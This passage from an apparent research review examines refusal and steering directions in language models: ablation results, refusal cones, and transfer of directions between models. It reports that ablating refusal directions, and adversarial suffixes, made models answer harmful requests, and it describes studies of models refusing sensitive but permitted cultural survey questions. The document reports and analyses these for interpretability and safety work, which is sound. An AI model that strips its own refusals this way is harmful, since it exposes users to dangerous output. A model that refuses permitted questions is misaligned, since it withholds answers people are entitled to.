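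As a simplified example, suppose two models each encode an upcoming refusal at both the last token and an earlier template token, with a different direction at each position. Later layers use the last-token signal in model A and the earlier signal in model B. A score along the last-token direction predicts refusals perfectly in both models, but ablating that direction stops refusals only in A.

The increased refusals in Qwen and Gemma need a different explanation, and the position of the zero score can be at most part of it. Ablation sets the score to zero, which moves every activation towards refusal if both class averages are well below zero. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by first removing the direction's component along the average activation, so that the average activation scored zero. Refusals still rose to 95% in Qwen and 100% in Gemma.

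General disruption is a more plausible explanation, because refusals rose in the two models that ablation disturbed most, Qwen and Gemma. Arditi and colleagues required that ablation barely change a model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They limited the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same, to 0.1. Here it was 0.04 in Command R, 0.25 in Mistral, 0.28 in Llama, 1.59 in Qwen and 11.34 in Gemma.

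Ablating a random direction changed refusal rates by at most two percentage points, but this is a weak control because a random direction carries very little of an activation. A stricter control was to ablate the direction of the average activation. In Llama, this cut refusals from 69% to 34%, while ablating the refusal direction in the same test cut them only to 62%. Llama's response to ablation is therefore poor evidence that its refusal direction has a specific effect. The evidence is better for Mistral, where the stricter control left refusals almost unchanged.

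Adding the full difference moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests, so an activation near the harmful average may still lead to an answer. This could explain why addition had no effect on Mistral. The explanation is less convincing for Gemma, which refused about two thirds of them.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. Activations tend to grow longer in later layers, so a rule that picks the longest difference favours those layers. In all five models, it picked a layer 81% to 84% of the way through. Arditi and colleagues instead chose directions by their effect on refusal, and found some that controlled earlier Qwen and Gemma models. In Qwen3, four of the 21 candidate layers met the KL limit, so a different layer might have worked. No candidate layer in Mistral or Gemma met it. The study shows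 that a standard method can produce a good readout with little control over the model, but it doesn't rule out a controlling direction in Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

### Differences within one model

Even within one model, directions for the same behaviour can differ a lot. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes. Braun computed steering vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself.

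Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 between different prompt formats. Vectors read at an answer already included in the prompt differed most from those read just before the model would answer. Braun attributes this to the model preparing a different token at each point. The vectors still steered about equally well on average. A low cosine between two models' directions may therefore reflect differences in prompt format and reading position as much as differences between the models.

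Adding tools to the context can also rotate a direction. When Gupta and colleagues recomputed their directions from tool-enabled prompts, the new directions had cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 with the chat directions in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama. The same change of format can therefore rotate a direction much more in one model than in another. Yet the chat direction predicted unsafe calls best in Llama, so here too the cosine was a poor indicator of how well a direction predicts.

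Layers and components have to match as well. Arditi and colleagues found their best refusal directions at very different depths across models, and Bosco and Srinivasan had to steer different components in different architectures. Steering strengths don't carry over either. For addition, Gupta and colleagues used a strength of about 7 units in Mistral and 18,500 in Gemma.

### A refusal policy that depends on training

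Refusal directions also depend on what each model has learned to refuse. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) studied this by testing 26 models on 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared the models' answers with those of people in each country. Twenty-nine of the questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance.

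When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers at the first token of its reply. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human average, the answers inferred from these probabilities scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions, while the answers that the models gave freely scored 0.690. They call this pattern an alignment veto, because training appears to block an answer without erasing the information behind it. The difference is small, and on average it disappeared when they widened the sensitive set to 222 questions.

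How often models refused depended more on their training than on their size. OLMo-3 32B refused 9.3%, 18.6% and then 35.7% of sensitive questions at three successive stages of training. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and extra refusals on sensitive questions was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. A direction that contrasts refused with answered prompts would therefore be based on different prompts at different stages, even within one model family.

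Zahraei and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the veto inside the models. These autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. In Tulu 3 8B, they found a feature that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, under 0.4% of the moderately sensitive ones and none of the harmless ones. Its F1 score for identifying sensitive questions was about 0.41, compared with about 0.07 for the best features in OLMo and Llama.

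The paper concludes that the gate recurs across models but that its encoding varies. The search used only five autoencoders per model for OLMo and Llama, instead of 30, and OLMo's were applied at the first layer, so a comparable feature could exist elsewhere in these models.

The evidence that a common mechanism causes the refusals is also limited. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a refusal direction raised refusals from 15% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered them to zero. But the test used only 20 questions at each strength, so the drop to zero was a change in only three replies. Ablating the refusal direction at a single layer of Tulu removed every refusal, but ablating random directions removed 88% of them. In Llama, ablating the refusal direction did not remove significantly more refusals than ablating random directions at any layer.

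A patching test in Tulu gives stronger evidence. Zahraei and colleagues took questions that the model refused for one country but answered for another, and replaced the activations from the refused version with those from the answered version. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while the reverse replacement turned only seven of 48 answers into refusals. Selective refusal is well supported across model families, but the claim that the same internal gate produces it is not, because the test covered eight questions in one model.

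### Refusal as a cone of directions

A model may also have many directions that control refusal, and averaging finds only one of them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent, so the resulting directions are not training-free. They optimised each direction so that ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but left replies to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

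They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller Qwen models.

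If refusal occupies a cone of directions, two models' difference-in-means directions could differ even if their coordinates matched. Suppose both models can refuse along b₁, which responds to violence, and b₂, which responds to illegality, but training has made the first model respond more strongly to violence and the second to illegality. The same prompts then give a difference in means of (3, 1) in the first model and (1, 3) in the second. Both directions lie in the same cone, but their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6.

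In this example, either direction would still work in both models. But if the models have different cones, a direction carried from one could fall outside the other's. Wollschläger and colleagues computed a separate cone for each model and did not test whether a map carries one cone onto another.

Perpendicular directions in a cone can still affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions where ablating one leaves the others' cosine similarity with the activations unchanged. Ablating four or more of these together in Gemma removed refusals more effectively than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several mean directions from different layers did not produce the same gain, which suggests that averaging captures only part of the mechanism.

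Optimisation could find directions that the model never uses in practice. To check this, the researchers trained nonsense suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions when added to harmful prompts. The suffixes suppressed it and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so input text can affect that direction. However, the search was not fully independent of the difference-in-means direction it was meant to improve on, because the target replies for the optimisation came from steering with that direction.

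Cones also make orthogonal vectors less reliable as controls in tests of transfer. A vector perpendicular to the native refusal direction may still affect refusal because it lies elsewhere in the cone. A random vector remains a useful control because it is very unlikely to point into a five-dimensional cone in a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Behaviours that one direction fits poorly

Some behaviours are hard to steer with any single vector, even in the model it came from. In Braun's tests on Llama 2, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

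He found two measures that predict these failures from the data used to build the vector. The first, directional agreement, uses pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the mean of these differences is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. It is close to 1 if the differences all point the same way, and low if they point in different directions.

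The second measures how well the steering vector separates the two classes:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the two classes, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure were associated with larger steering effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way.

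These measures are useful for comparing behaviours, but high agreement does not guarantee good steering. Prompts with explicit instructions produced much more consistent differences than the standard format, yet their vectors steered no better on average. The instructions may have added a consistent signal that was mostly unrelated to the behaviour in the test.

Steering success is also partly shared across models. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) found that behaviours easy to steer in Llama 2 7B also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 14B. If so, a behaviour that one direction fits poorly in the source model is likely to transfer poorly, however good the map between the models.

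### What shared structure predicts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that models should share structure. It proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned more closely with vision models.

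Their claim concerns similarities between inputs, not coordinates. If f(x) is a model's activation on input x, they describe the representation by its kernel:

K(x, y) = f(x)·f(y)

Rotating all the activations changes every coordinate but leaves the kernel K the same. Two models with identical kernels could therefore have refusal directions with a cosine of zero. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect a vector copied from one model to work in another that was trained separately.

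It does support repeating the recipe. The score of a new input x on an unnormalised difference in means is

r·f(x) = average of K(p, x) over positive examples p − average of K(n, x) over negative examples n

The score a native direction gives an input depends only on the kernel, which is the set of inner products between the model's activations. If two models had identical kernels and used the same examples, their native directions would give every input the same score. A rotation would also map one model's activations exactly onto the other's, so it could transfer a direction between them without error.

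Real models fall short of this, and the main evidence for convergence is about a weaker kind of similarity. Huh and colleagues mostly measured how often an input has the same nearest neighbours in two models. Those neighbours can still be at different distances, and a difference in means depends on the distances. For example, a prompt's two nearest neighbours may be 1 and 2 units away in one model and 1 and 10 in another.

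Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures inflate the scores of large models. Wider activations raise some scores even for unrelated representations, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between inputs and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, as did agreement on local distances, but agreement on nearest neighbours remained.

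The dispute isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove the global trend, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what models are converging to.

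Much of this debate compares vision models with language models, but two chat models probably have more in common. The maps fitted by Sadeghi and Becker are more direct evidence. They explained about half to two thirds of the variation in another model's activations on neutral text, so the models share substantial structure, but their kernels are far from identical.

Even a perfect match between activations would not guarantee that steering transfers, because a kernel doesn't describe how later layers use an activation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that similarity was concentrated in layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. This fits with readouts transferring better than steering vectors. However, untrained models scored higher than trained ones on the paper's similarity measure (0.864 against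 0.612), so some of the measured similarity comes from the architecture rather than from training.

### Which causes a map can correct

| Cause | What a fitted map can do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Correct most of the mismatch, given enough suitable text | Errors on text unlike the text used to fit it |
| Layer and component | Connect any chosen pair of layers or components | Which ones to choose |
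| Token position and template | Correct the mismatch if fitted on the same positions and templates | Formats missing from the fitting data, such as tool descriptions |
| Refusal policy | Carry over the source model's policy | What the target model will refuse |
| Several directions | Carry each direction separately | Whether they control the target model |
| Reading and acting | Carry the vector to a matching activation | How the target's later layers respond to it |

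Under the readout rule, a direction carried from a source model to a target model estimates the score the source would have given. A direction that tracks refusals therefore predicts what the source would refuse, even when the target would answer, and a perfect map between the models would not fix this difference in policy.

This could be useful for a veto if the source model is stricter, but it is a problem if the operator wants to predict the target's own behaviour. A direction that contrasts harmful with harmless prompts depends less directly on policy, but the two kinds of direction overlap, with cosine similarities from 0.69 to 0.86 in the five models that Gupta and colleagues studied.

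A map can also be accurate overall but lose the part of an activation that controls behaviour. Fitting minimises the total error across coordinates, so coordinates with high variance affect the fit most. Suppose the total variance of the target's activations is 1,000 and a coordinate with a variance of 1 controls refusal. A map that misses this coordinate completely can still explain 99.9% of the variance. Researchers can detect this loss only by testing what the carried vector does in the target model.
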